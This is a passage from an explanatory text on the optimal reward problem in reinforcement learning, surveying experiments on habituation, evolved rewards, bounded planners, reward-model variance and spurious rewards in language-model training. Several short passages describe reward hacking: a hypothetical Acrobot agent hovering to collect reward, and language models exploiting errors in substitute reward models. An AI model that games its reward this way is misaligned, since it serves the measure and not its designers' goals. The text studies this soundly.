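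In the large world, habituation helped for a different reason. Without it, an agent that compares its reward with a fixed aspiration level ρ gives lower and lower values to the empty squares it keeps revisiting. It lands on such squares again after a meal, so it can learn to avoid the food. Dubey and colleagues observed agents that lingered next to the food or took detours on the way to it. The value of a square with no food can fall as far as −w₃ρ/(1 − γ) without habituation, but only to −w₃ρ/(1 − γ + w₂) with it. At w₂ = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the second limit is 61 times closer to zero. In a simpler version of this world, lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life also raised average fitness, from 132 to 145.

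The designer could have achieved the same results by changing the agent's settings instead of its reward. With W = w₁ + w₂ + w₃, we can rearrange the agent's update so that all the terms in Q(s, a) come together:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + w₂) [ (W r − w₃ρ)/(1 + w₂) + (γ/(1 + w₂)) max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

This is ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of α(1 + w₂) and a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂). An agent with w₂ = 0.6 and γ = 0.99 therefore behaves like an agent without habituation that has a discount factor of 0.62 and a learning rate 1.6 times as high. With habituation, the agent gives less weight to distant rewards and revises its value estimates faster, which is useful when the food keeps moving.

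Comparison likewise corresponds to a change in the starting values, although Dubey and colleagues report that optimistic starting values could not account for its benefits. An agent that compares its reward with a fixed standard ρ and does not habituate makes exactly the same choices as an agent that has the plain reward and a table whose entries all start at ρ/(1 − γ), which is 90 for ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. This is because adding ρ/(1 − γ) to every entry of the first agent's table turns its update into the second agent's, apart from the scale of the rewards. All the agents in the experiment had a discount factor of 0.99 and a table that started at 0, so the designer could correct these settings only through the reward.

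The smaller differences in the table are somewhat uncertain. Dubey and colleagues used the same 100 environments to choose the rewards and to score them, which favours types of reward with more combinations to try. In the world with moving food, adding habituation to comparison raised the score by 177, while fitness varied by more than 500 from one environment to the next. The difference between 840 and 2,669 is far too large to result from reusing the environments.

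Comparison did not help everywhere. In a second set of experiments, agents chose repeatedly between ten options with random payoffs. When the options differed clearly, a fixed standard raised average fitness from 4,384 to 4,649, and a standard that rose early in life raised it to 4,796. When the options were nearly equal, comparison lowered the agents' own reward without changing their fitness. When the payoffs kept drifting, a fixed standard lowered fitness from 32,220 to 30,880, while a standard that rose at every step raised it to 34,609. Agents with the rising standard gained the most fitness but received less and less reward. Dubey and colleagues compare this to people who grow richer but no happier, though they warn against drawing firm conclusions about people from such simple simulations.

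### Rewards for food in simulated evolution

In the experiments so far, a designer scored every reward. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, instead simulated a population in which rewards spread only if the agents that carry them have children. The agents search for food in a flat arena and lose energy by moving and by staying alive. Those with more energy live longer and have more children. A child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes but must learn how to behave from scratch.

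The reward has two parts. The weight w_food multiplies the amount of food eaten, and the weight w_act multiplies the force of the agent's movements. Both weights start near zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times in each environment, for about ten million steps. The maximum rate at which food grew back was the same everywhere, so food was denser in a smaller arena:

| Environment | Average life (steps) | Food eaten per step | Evolved weight for food | Evolved weight for movement |
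|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arena | 120,668 | 0.0045 | slightly positive | no clear direction |
| Standard arena | 6,310 | 0.001 | strongly positive | strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Large arena | 5,718 | 0.0008 | strongly positive | similar, but somewhat lower |
| Food always near the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
| Food cluster moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.00096 | strongly positive | mostly negative in all five runs |

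Where food was easy to find, a strong reward for food did not evolve. Kanagawa and Doya explain that selection was too weak, because agents ate enough under almost any reward. J(r) is nearly flat in this case, so even the best reward is hardly better than the others. Long lives may also have contributed. Agents in the small arena lived 19 times as long as those in the standard one, which left fewer generations in ten million steps for the weights to move away from zero.

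The positive rewards for movement are surprising, since movement uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that these rewards help newborns, which must start moving to find their first meal. The agents update their behaviour only once every 1,024 steps, so an agent that lives for the average time in the standard arena gets about six updates. A reward that gets the agent moving early may be worth the energy the agent wastes later. When the food cluster moved from corner to corner, agents lived about as long as in the standard arena, but the reward for movement was mostly negative. The location of the food can therefore change the evolved reward even if food is equally hard to get.

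Less important parts of the reward varied widely between runs. When Kanagawa and Doya added a second food with a fifth of the energy of normal food, its reward weight was negative in some runs and positive in others. When they added a poisonous food that reduced the agents' energy, its weight was positive in most runs, though lower than the weight for normal food. The agents still survived. An evolved reward therefore need not be optimal in every detail, and its weights are most reliable for the features of the environment that matter most for survival.

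*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) adds predators, whose rewards also evolve. Each simulation starts with 150 prey and 10 predators, and the reward functions include weights for prey and for predators as well as for eating and movement. The study also tests stationary pitfalls that badly injure the agents, to separate the effects of the predators' movement and deadliness. In a typical run, the two populations rose and fell in cycles of about a million steps. At the reported rate of 473 to 501 prey generations in 10.24 million steps, one cycle spans almost 50 generations of prey but only about five of predators. A prey animal may therefore live its whole life while predators are common, or while they are rare, but the reward it passes on has to serve its descendants in both conditions. The definition of an optimal reward takes the distribution of environments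 as given, but in these simulations the distribution changes as the rewards of both species evolve.

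## How does the optimal reward change with the agent's design?

Two agents can need different rewards even if they have the same environment, lifetime and designer. This was true of the one-step and two-step planners in the keys-and-chests example, and of agents with different exploration rates in Fish-or-Bait.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, call an agent bounded if limits on its computation, memory or learning method keep it from the best possible behaviour. They claim that a well-chosen reward can make up for part of the loss, and that the reward that does this depends on the kind of limit. Sorg notes in his thesis that a new reward would not obviously help, because an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too. The key bonus leaves the one-step planner just as short-sighted, but it helps because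 short-sighted choices now lead to the chests.

### How far the agent looks ahead

In the first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid. The rows are three dead-end corridors that join only in the left column. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the average number of worms eaten per step. The bird sees the whole grid, including the worm, and plans to a fixed depth with a model it learns by counting.

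The designer can choose two weights, one for food and one for novelty:

r(s, a) = w_food · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w_new · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The novelty term is 0 when c is 1 and 0.9 times w_new when c is 10. Setting w_food to 1 and w_new to 0 gives r_F.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, measuring fitness over 200,000 steps and averaging 200 runs. The best reward did no better than r_F at depths 0, 8 and 9. It did much better at depths 1 to 7, and in some cases a planner using it matched or beat one that used r_F and looked two steps further ahead.

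At depth 0, every action scores zero under any reward, so the bird moves at random and the designer's choice of reward makes no difference. At depth 8, the bird can plan as far as the next worm's reward from anywhere on the grid, because the longest trip takes six moves, eating takes another step, and the reward arrives one step later. With r_F, the bird takes the shortest route every time. By a simple count, it eats a worm every 6⅓ steps on average, and no reward can improve on that.

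A planner of depth 5 recognises the worm only when it is at most three moves away. The next worm is always five or six moves away, so with r_F the bird has to cover the first two or three moves at random, often bumping into walls or turning back. The reward for novelty makes the bird leave the dead end and try the other corridors in turn, so it gets within range of the worm much sooner.

Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limit, with the largest gain somewhere between a helpless agent and an unbounded one. The keys-and-chests example fits, with a gain of 0 at depth 0, 4 at depth 1 and 0 at depth 2. The zero gain at both extremes follows from the definition, but the definition doesn't require the gain to rise to a single peak between them.

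### An agent that cannot see its food

The second experiment uses the same grid and the same two weights, but the bird now notices a worm only when standing on it. The bird's planning depth is no longer limited, but it treats its current observation as the whole state, so it does not remember which corridors it has already checked.

Singh and colleagues report the number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps, and Sorg and colleagues report the rate over 200,000 steps:

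| Agent | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Plans with r_F | 1.1 | 0.0000086 |
| Plans with the best reward (w_food = 0.147, w_new = 0.989) | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | not reported | 0.1153 |

With r_F, the bird eats about one worm in its life, far fewer than if it moved at random. This happens because of the bird's model. Until the first meal, the model contains no food, so all actions score zero and the bird wanders. Suppose it then finds a worm in the top corridor. Its model now predicts that going to the end of that corridor sometimes leads to food. The new worm is in one of the other corridors, where the bird has no record of food. The bird returns to the top corridor, finds nothing and lowers its estimate. After n visits with one success, the estimate is 1/n, which is never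 zero, and no other route in the model has any value. The bird therefore keeps visiting the top corridor, which stays empty until the bird eats somewhere else. A bird that moves at random sometimes enters the other corridors and finds the worm.

The best reward encourages the bird to go where it has not been recently, without making its model any more accurate. The weight for novelty is almost seven times the weight for food, but the bird still eats when it finds a worm. For example, an action last taken 20 steps ago earns only 0.05 more for novelty than one last taken 10 steps ago, while a meal earns 0.147.

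Potential-based shaping could not have helped the bird, because the planner already follows the best policy for its faulty model and shaping leaves that policy unchanged. The bird has to search again after every meal, so it needs a lasting change in what it pursues. The usual exploration bonuses would not provide this because they fade as an agent gains experience.

The last row of the table shows the remaining loss. A bird that remembers where it has looked eats a worm every 8.7 steps, which matches the shortest possible search. Without this memory, a bird with the best reward needs about 13.4 steps. A better reward can therefore partly replace memory, through the same preference for novelty that helped the short-sighted planner.

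### An agent with a faulty model

In the next two experiments, the agent is limited by how it models its world. The model predicts the bird's location, the worm's location and hunger separately, each from only a few facts. This saves memory, and the predictions are accurate in most places, but each of the two worlds has a spot where they fail.

In the Dark Room world, the bird's location sensor cannot tell apart two adjacent squares in the middle of the grid, so its model mixes up what happens in them. With r_F, the bird keeps entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, because the model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the Windy world, a fan in one square blows away from the worm, and 95% of the bird's moves from that square fail. The model ignores the link between the worm's location and the wind, so with r_F the bird tries to push through. In both worlds,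 the bird would do better to walk around the obstacle.

The designer can reward food, penalise errors of the model, and reward actions the bird has rarely tried. The last of these fades with experience and gets the bird to build a model in the first place. The penalty has to distinguish a wrong model from an unpredictable world, because ordinary moves also fail 10% of the time. Sorg and colleagues therefore use a running average of signed errors. If an outcome has probability p and the model predicts it with probability p̂, the error is 1 − p̂ when the outcome occurs and −p̂ when it does not. Its average is

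p(1 − p̂) + (1 − p)(−p̂) = p − p̂

which is zero for a correct model, however random the world is. The penalty is based on the square of the running average, so it stays small where the model is right.

They also gave the bird in each world the reward found for the other:

| Reward | Weights for food, model error and rarely tried actions | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
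| None (random behaviour) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| r_F | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that walks around | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The best reward for each world closes 99% of the gap between r_F and the best detour in Dark Room, and 96% in Windy. When each world's reward is used in the other, the bird does equally well in Dark Room and still closes 91% of the gap in Windy. Different things go wrong in the two worlds, but the bird has the same faulty model in both, and the reward leads it to avoid whatever it models badly.

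Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. Both worlds have a detour, so the bird loses little by avoiding the difficult squares. If the only way to the worm led through the dark room, a strong penalty for model errors could keep the bird from reaching it.

### An agent that lumps states together

Sorg and colleagues designed these grids themselves, so they also tried Acrobot, a standard test problem. The agent controls a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint, somewhat like a gymnast on a bar. It can apply force only at the joint between the two links, and has to swing the tip of the arm above a certain line. The designer wants the agent to do this 50 times in as few steps as possible.

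The agent is a Q-learner, but joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it cannot keep a separate table entry for each state. Instead, it divides each of the four quantities into k bins and groups states that share bins, using many overlapping divisions. More bins help the agent distinguish states that need different actions, but it generalises less and so learns more slowly.

The reward r_F gives −1 at every step. The designed rewards have the form a + b·h, where h is the height of the tip, from −1 when the arm hangs straight down to 1 when it points straight up. The goal is at h = 0.5. A reward of about −0.1 + h was best at every resolution, and it reduced the number of steps at all except k = 2, where the bins were too coarse for the agent to use height information. For many values of k, changing the reward helped more than finding a better k.

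This reward would be risky for a more capable agent. It is positive at any height above 0.1, and the agent does not discount future rewards, so an agent that could hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would earn more by staying there forever than by finishing. The Q-learner evidently did not learn to do this within 50 attempts, so the reward was a useful guide for this agent.

### Is the search for a reward worth its computing time?

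These experiments ignore the computation needed to find the reward. A designer with a fixed amount of computing power could use it for deeper planning instead, which also reduces the agent's need for a specially designed reward. Bratman and colleagues call the benefit weak mitigation if some reward works better than the designer's own objective, and strong mitigation if the designer still gains after accounting for the computation used in the search.

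They tested this by giving each agent a limited time per decision. The conventional agent uses all of that time to plan with r_F. In the other agent, one part plans with the current reward while a second part adjusts that reward during the agent's life, based on how well the agent does by the designer's measure. This agent therefore has less time for planning.

In a small foraging grid, learning the reward was better if the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the conventional agent was better, and at a planning depth of 11 it behaved optimally. The other tasks used planners that sample possible futures instead of examining all of them:

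| Task | When learning the reward was better |
|---|---|
| Larger grid with pits, correct model supplied | below about 8 ms per decision |
| The same with dark rooms, faulty model supplied | below about 2 ms |
| Either grid, model learned by the agent | at every time limit tested |
| Taxi that collects and delivers passengers, correct model supplied | below about 4 ms |

The thresholds in milliseconds depend on the computers of 2012, but the reversal in the small grid shows more generally that a designer with plenty of computing time should use it for planning. On the larger grids, learning the reward was better at every time limit if the agent also had to learn its model. Bratman and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that made the agent explore, which improved the model. More planning time would not have given the agent the experience it gained by exploring.

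In the taxi task, no single reward from the set helped much. The agent needed one reward for reaching the passenger and another afterwards, so Bratman and colleagues let the second part choose a reward for each state. This worked when the agent had a correct model of the task, but not when it had to learn the model. They suspect that the changing model misled the second part.

Another experiment used the board game Othello, in which the designer cares only about winning. The learned rewards gave each square a weight and depended on which player held it. At the most thorough planning setting, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision. Given the same time, the agent that learned its reward still won more often than the one that did not. Each agent played 30,000 games per trial against the same fixed opponent, so the learned weights may partly reflect that opponent's weaknesses.

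### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Researchers have since found a similar dependence in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. For these models, the agent's action is its reply to a prompt, and its policy gives a probability to each possible reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second program, the reward model, learns to score replies as people would. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

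Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy is not enough. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number θ_y for each reply y and chooses replies by softmax. If π(y) is the probability of reply y, r(y) its reward and r̄ the average reward, then training changes θ_y in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

If the language model's likely replies all have nearly the same reward, r(y) − r̄ is close to zero for each of them. Replies with very different rewards do not help if the model almost never writes them, because π(y) is then close to zero.

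Suppose there are three possible replies: A is bad, B is fair and C is excellent. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, which ranks them correctly. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, which wrongly ranks B above C. Suppose also that a language model writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. With the accurate rewards, the push toward B is 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.005), or 0.0025. With the inaccurate ones, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25, which is a hundred times stronger. The language model therefore improves faster with the inaccurate rewards, at least until it has learned to avoid A.

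For a language model that writes B and C equally often, the ranking reverses. The accurate rewards push it toward C with a strength of about 0.25, while the inaccurate ones push it away from C and toward B. So which reward model is better depends on what the language model already does.

Razin and colleagues prove both points more generally. They use the variance of the likely replies' rewards to measure how far a reward model separates those replies. The training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold lower variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that, for some pairs of reward models, the starting policy determines which one leads to fast training and which to arbitrarily slow training. The second proof assumes a separate adjustable number for each reply, as in the formula above. Both proofs assume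 exact updates, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model in place of human judgement as the measure of true quality. They trained five imperfect reward models and made a sixth that ranked every pair of replies correctly but compressed the differences between scores. The sixth model's scores had a variance of 0.111. The highest variance among the other five was 0.630, from a model that ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own replies correctly. True quality increased much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with this one. After one pass through the data, the increase had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own replies, although these figures come from very few reward models.

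Training directly on the measure of true quality, which had a variance of only 0.256, was also slower at first than training on an imperfect substitute. In longer runs, quality under the substitutes levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the language model learned to exploit the substitutes' errors. The best reward thus also depends on the length of training, and longer training favours r_F.

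A second experiment used four public reward models to train language models from two families, and the best reward model differed between language models. High variance alone did not make a reward model the best choice. One had the highest variance for every language model but was inaccurate, so its own scores rose most while true quality did not.

These results concern how quickly the policy improves, and the replies it writes during training don't count toward fitness. The optimal reward problem allows this measure of fitness, but Razin and colleagues compared a few given reward models rather than searching for the best one.

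### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. Their main example was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that specialises in mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The rewards raised its score by these amounts:

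| The model earns a reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| a correct answer | 29.1 |
| the answer it gave most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| nothing in particular (a coin toss decides) | 21.4 |
| putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from the reward for wrong answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference in how each model behaved before this training.

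Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It solved 61% of the problems for which it used code and 28% of the others. Training increased the share of answers with code to 90% or more, even with random rewards. If the success rates with and without code had stayed the same, the rise to 95.6% under random rewards would add about 10 points to the model's score, roughly half of the gain. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

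The same change to a reward can help one agent and hurt another. Shao and colleagues rewarded models for boxed answers, then changed the reward so that answers with Python no longer earned it. The original reward had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lowered the score of one version of OLMo 2, which used code in 98% of its answers but did better without it. The changed reward no longer helped the Qwen model, but it raised the OLMo model's score by 8.9 points.

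It is harder to explain why random rewards should favour code at all. The training method compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem, so random rewards push each kind of answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each token, or piece of text. If the limit is 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.1 only to 0.12, but from 0.9 all the way to 1. This may favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards no longer led to consistent gains. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the February 2026 revision they give clipping as the explanation and say that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

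Other researchers have challenged both the gains and the explanation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers with surprising results of this kind, including this one, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. Better prompts and settings could have achieved some of the gains without training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports the evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when shown the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On a test whose problems the models had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues had also found a clear advantage for correct rewards on the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems were newer than the models.

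Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tried to settle the question by testing more models. They found gains from random rewards in Llama models too, so memorised problems cannot be the whole explanation. They also calculated that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which does not by itself improve them. They mention another group that found no consistent gain from random rewards and sometimes a loss. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

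The results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B show less about the optimal reward problem than they may seem to. The reward for correct answers is the fitness-based reward, r_F, and it produced the largest gain, so none of the other rewards improved on it. Random rewards also don't meet the definition of a reward function, which has to depend on the agent's history. Fitness here is the finished model's test score, which is a poor measure of what the designer wants if the model has memorised the test.

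Comparing model families also varies many things at once, including the training data and the habits the models learned from it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) comes closer to varying the agent alone. It describes an experiment in which two checkpoints, saved versions of a language model, trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. One changed more than the other, so the effect of training depended on the learner's state.

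## When is the fitness function itself an optimal reward?

The fitness-based reward r_F is optimal if it leads the agent to behave as well as any agent could in the same environments. Agents with short lifetimes, shallow planning or a discount factor that differs from the designer's often don't behave that well, and another reward may then serve the designer better. Potential-based shaping adds guidance to r_F without changing which policies are optimal, but for some agents even the best such addition does worse than a reward of another form.

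### Three meanings of "equal"

The claim that the optimal reward equals the fitness function can mean that r_F is one of the best rewards in R, that it is the unique best reward in R, or that the best reward ranks histories in the same order as F.

In the keys-and-chests example, a reward can be optimal without ranking histories the way F does. The planner that looks two steps ahead reaches a fitness of 5, the highest possible, both with r_F and with the 0.5 bonus for taking a key, so both rewards are optimal for it. With the bonus, a life with one key and nine crumbs has a higher total reward than a life with ten crumbs (1.4 versus 1), even though its fitness is lower (0.9 versus 1).

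A reward can also rank histories of equal length exactly as F does and still work better than r_F. For example, adding a small penalty at every step can help a Q-learner explore.

Since optimal rewards are rarely unique, the more useful question is when r_F is one of them.

### When no reward can improve on r_F

Consider all the rules that give a probability to each action after each possible history. Let J_max be the highest expected fitness that any such rule achieves under P. An agent with reward r follows one of these rules, even while it is still learning, so J(r) ≤ J_max. If J(r_F) = J_max, then for every r in R

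J(r) ≤ J_max = J(r_F)

and r_F is optimal.

The same argument limits what the designer can gain when r_F falls short:

J(r*) − J(r_F) ≤ J_max − J(r_F)

For the one-step planner with keys and chests, the limit is 5 − 1 = 4, and the key bonus gains all of it. For the bird that cannot see its food, the limit is about 0.115 worms per step, and the best reward the search found gained about 0.075.

J_max is the most an agent can achieve without knowing in advance which environment it is in. For example, in the room with food in one of four equally likely corners, J_max is 27.5, not 35.

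An agent meets the condition if it finds the behaviour with the highest expected total of r_F under P. That total is fitness itself, so the agent maximises expected fitness. This is demanding because the agent has to add up rewards as the designer does, account for how long it will live and which environments are likely, and weigh what it loses by learning against what it gains.

The reward r_F can also be optimal for an agent that performs badly. A planner with a depth of 0 acts at random whatever its reward, so every reward is optimal for it. If every possible life has the same fitness, no reward can do better than r_F. The one-step planner does best with r_F if the only alternative is a reward of 2 for every key, since that alternative leads to a fitness of 0.

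### Four kinds of agent

Sorg compares four agents to show where a better reward can help. The designer always chooses the agent's settings, such as its planning depth, to maximise expected fitness, but has different options in each case:

| | Settings the designer can afford | Any settings at all |
|---|---|---|
| Reward must be r_F | A | B |
| Any reward in R | C | D |

A step to the right or down the table gives the designer more options, since R contains r_F. In expected fitness, therefore, A ≤ B ≤ D and A ≤ C ≤ D. Sorg adds that B and D are equal, because an unbounded agent with r_F already achieves the highest possible fitness. Putting these together gives

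A ≤ C ≤ B = D

Sorg's main claim is that in many cases C is strictly better than A.

The keys-and-chests example can supply numbers. Suppose R contains r_F and the reward with the 0.5 key bonus, and the designer can choose the planning depth from a limited set:

| Available depths | A | C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 5 |
| 0 or 1 | 1.75 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With r_F as its reward, the depth-1 planner does worse than the depth-0 agent, which acts at random. Planning one step ahead therefore helps only if the designer can add the key bonus. At depth 2, r_F is enough without the bonus.

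Sorg concludes that reward design has less opportunity to help as the set of available agents expands. This holds for the upper limit on the gain, B − A, which can shrink but not grow. But the gain itself, C − A, can rise before it falls. Here it rises from 0 to 3.25 and then returns to 0.

Sorg and colleagues first made this comparison in 2010 and offered the unbounded case as a conjecture. As printed, it states that agents E and F perform equally well. In that paper's table, E is the bounded agent and F is the unbounded agent, each with its best reward. If so, the right reward would make up for every limitation, but the bird that could not see its food ate far fewer worms than a bird with a memory, even with the best reward. The reason they give for the conjecture is that an unbounded agent can maximise the designer's objective directly. This supports a different claim, that an unbounded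 agent performs as well with r_F as with the best reward. Sorg's thesis makes that comparison and treats the equality as a consequence of the definitions.

The unbounded set contains every possible way of turning a reward into behaviour, including agents that ignore their reward and behave optimally anyway. Such an agent would reach J_max even if its reward were −r_F. The equality is therefore informative about r_F only if the agent tries to maximise its reward, and in that case it holds only if the agent succeeds.

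If R is large enough, the comparison becomes trivial for bounded agents too. Sorg points out that a reward can spell out any policy π:

r_π(s, a) = 0 if π(s) = a, and −1 otherwise

A planner that looks at least one step ahead and takes the highest-scoring action will follow π under this reward, however poor its model is. If R contains this reward with the best possible behaviour as π, C equals B even for a one-step planner. But the designer would already have to know the best behaviour to write that reward down.

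### Learning the best policy too late

An agent that is sure to learn the optimal policy eventually may still fall short of J_max, because fitness also depends on what happens before then. In Fish-or-Bait, a Q-learner with r_F would eventually have learned to fish, but most of the lifetimes Sorg tested were too short.

Behaving optimally over a whole life may even mean never learning the optimal policy. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) illustrate this in *BAMDP Shaping* with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives it a reward of 21 per step. It can crawl to a nearby bush for a reward of −5, but the bush has better food in only one case out of ten and none otherwise. They show that a caterpillar that discounts the future heavily enough should stay on the weed, so it never finds out whether the bush is better.

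The same is true of a short life. Suppose that a good bush gives 41 per step, that each crawl takes one step, and that the way back also costs 5. Over a life of T steps, a caterpillar that stays on the weed gains 21T. One that tries the bush gains 41T − 46 if the bush is good. If the bush is empty, it spends one step finding this out and another crawling back, and ends with 21T − 73. On average, it gains

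0.1 × (41T − 46) + 0.9 × (21T − 73) = 23T − 70.3

This is more than 21T only if T is at least 36. In a life of 30 steps, the best caterpillar never tries the bush, so in one life out of ten it misses the optimal policy for its environment. A caterpillar that always explores until it knows the optimal policy has lower expected fitness, which the designer could raise with a reward that discourages leaving the weed. In the 2024 version of the paper, Lidayan and colleagues note that theorists usually require a learning algorithm to converge on an optimal policy, and that algorithms that do may well explore too much.

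### When the agent discounts differently

Suppose the designer adds up payoffs without discounting, but the agent has a discount factor of 0.9. A payoff of 1.5 in five steps is then worth 1.5 × 0.9^5, or about 0.89, to the agent, so it takes a payoff of 1 now instead. The agent makes the right choice if the designer raises the reward for the later payoff above about 1.69. A reward of 2, for example, is worth about 1.18 to the agent.

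This correction works for only one delay. When the same payoff is one step away, the agent values it at 1.8 and prefers it to an immediate payoff of 1.7, although the designer would rather have the 1.7.

In principle, the designer can correct for every delay by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^(−t). This cancels the discount, so the agent's discounted sum equals fitness. But the factor grows very fast, reaching about 38,000 after 100 steps when γ = 0.9. The agent also has to keep track of time to predict its rewards.

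Even if the two discounts match, r_F may not be optimal for an agent that plans with a model learned from data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that such an agent can end up with a better policy if it plans with a shorter horizon, and so a lower discount factor, than the designer's. They attribute this to a form of overfitting. A longer horizon lets the planner choose among more policies, and some of these look good only because of errors in the model.

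For example, suppose an agent can have a payoff of 1 now or follow a path that takes ten steps and yields 5 one time in ten. The path is worth 0.5 on average. If the agent has tried it once and got the 5, its model predicts 5 every time. At γ = 0.99, the agent values the path at 4.5 and takes it. At γ = 0.8, it values the path at 0.54 and correctly takes the 1. A designer who cannot change the discount factor may be able to get a similar effect through the reward, as with the habituation term that Dubey and colleagues tested, which lowered their agents' effective discount factor.

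Jiang and colleagues point out that, with an exact model, a shorter planning horizon saves computing time but can lead to worse plans. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari use properties of the problem to derive limits on how much worse the plans can be. Some of these properties depend only on the reward function, so how much a planner loses by looking less far ahead depends partly on its reward.

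### Goals that the agent cannot receive as a reward

In some problems, r_F is not available to the agent. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered three kinds of task a designer might want to express through a reward: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. For each kind, they found tasks that no reward can express if it depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state.

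In one of their examples, an agent passes through two rooms and can go left or right in each. The designer wants it to go left in one room and right in the other, in either order. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then left and right must both be optimal actions in each room. An agent that goes left in both rooms therefore loses no reward, although the designer wanted to exclude this. The problem disappears if the state includes which way the agent went in the other room.

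Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tested, some of the sets were impossible to express with a reward. The proportion they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less similar to one another.

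Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from the designer's preferences over histories. If these satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, a utility function u represents them, and the designer can reward each step by the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by the step t. If u is fitness and is 0 for the empty history, these rewards add up to the fitness of the whole life. When fitness is the number of different rooms a robot has visited, the formula gives 1 for each first visit and 0 for every other step. But in general an agent has to remember its entire history to compute such a reward, and Bowling and colleagues note that this may be impossible for a bounded agent.

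They show that a reward for the current step alone is enough if and only if the preferences satisfy a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Utility then has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The count of rooms fails this test. A visit to the kitchen and a visit to the bathroom are each worth 1, so the difference between them is 0. If the agent has already visited the kitchen, the same two visits bring the total to 1 and 2, a difference of 1. No factor can turn 0 into 1, so no reward that depends only on the current room can express this goal, whatever the discount.

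If the designer can observe more than the agent, Bowling and colleagues let the designer compute the reward and send it to the agent. The designer's sensors then have to work for the agent's whole life, and the agent may still be unable to predict the reward from what it observes.

Some goals do not fit the definition of fitness, which gives each life its own score. Suppose a householder wants the cleanest floor possible, as long as the robot breaks no more than one vase every two months on average. Whether a month with one broken vase is acceptable depends on the other months. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can violate the axioms of rational choice, in which case no utility function represents them.

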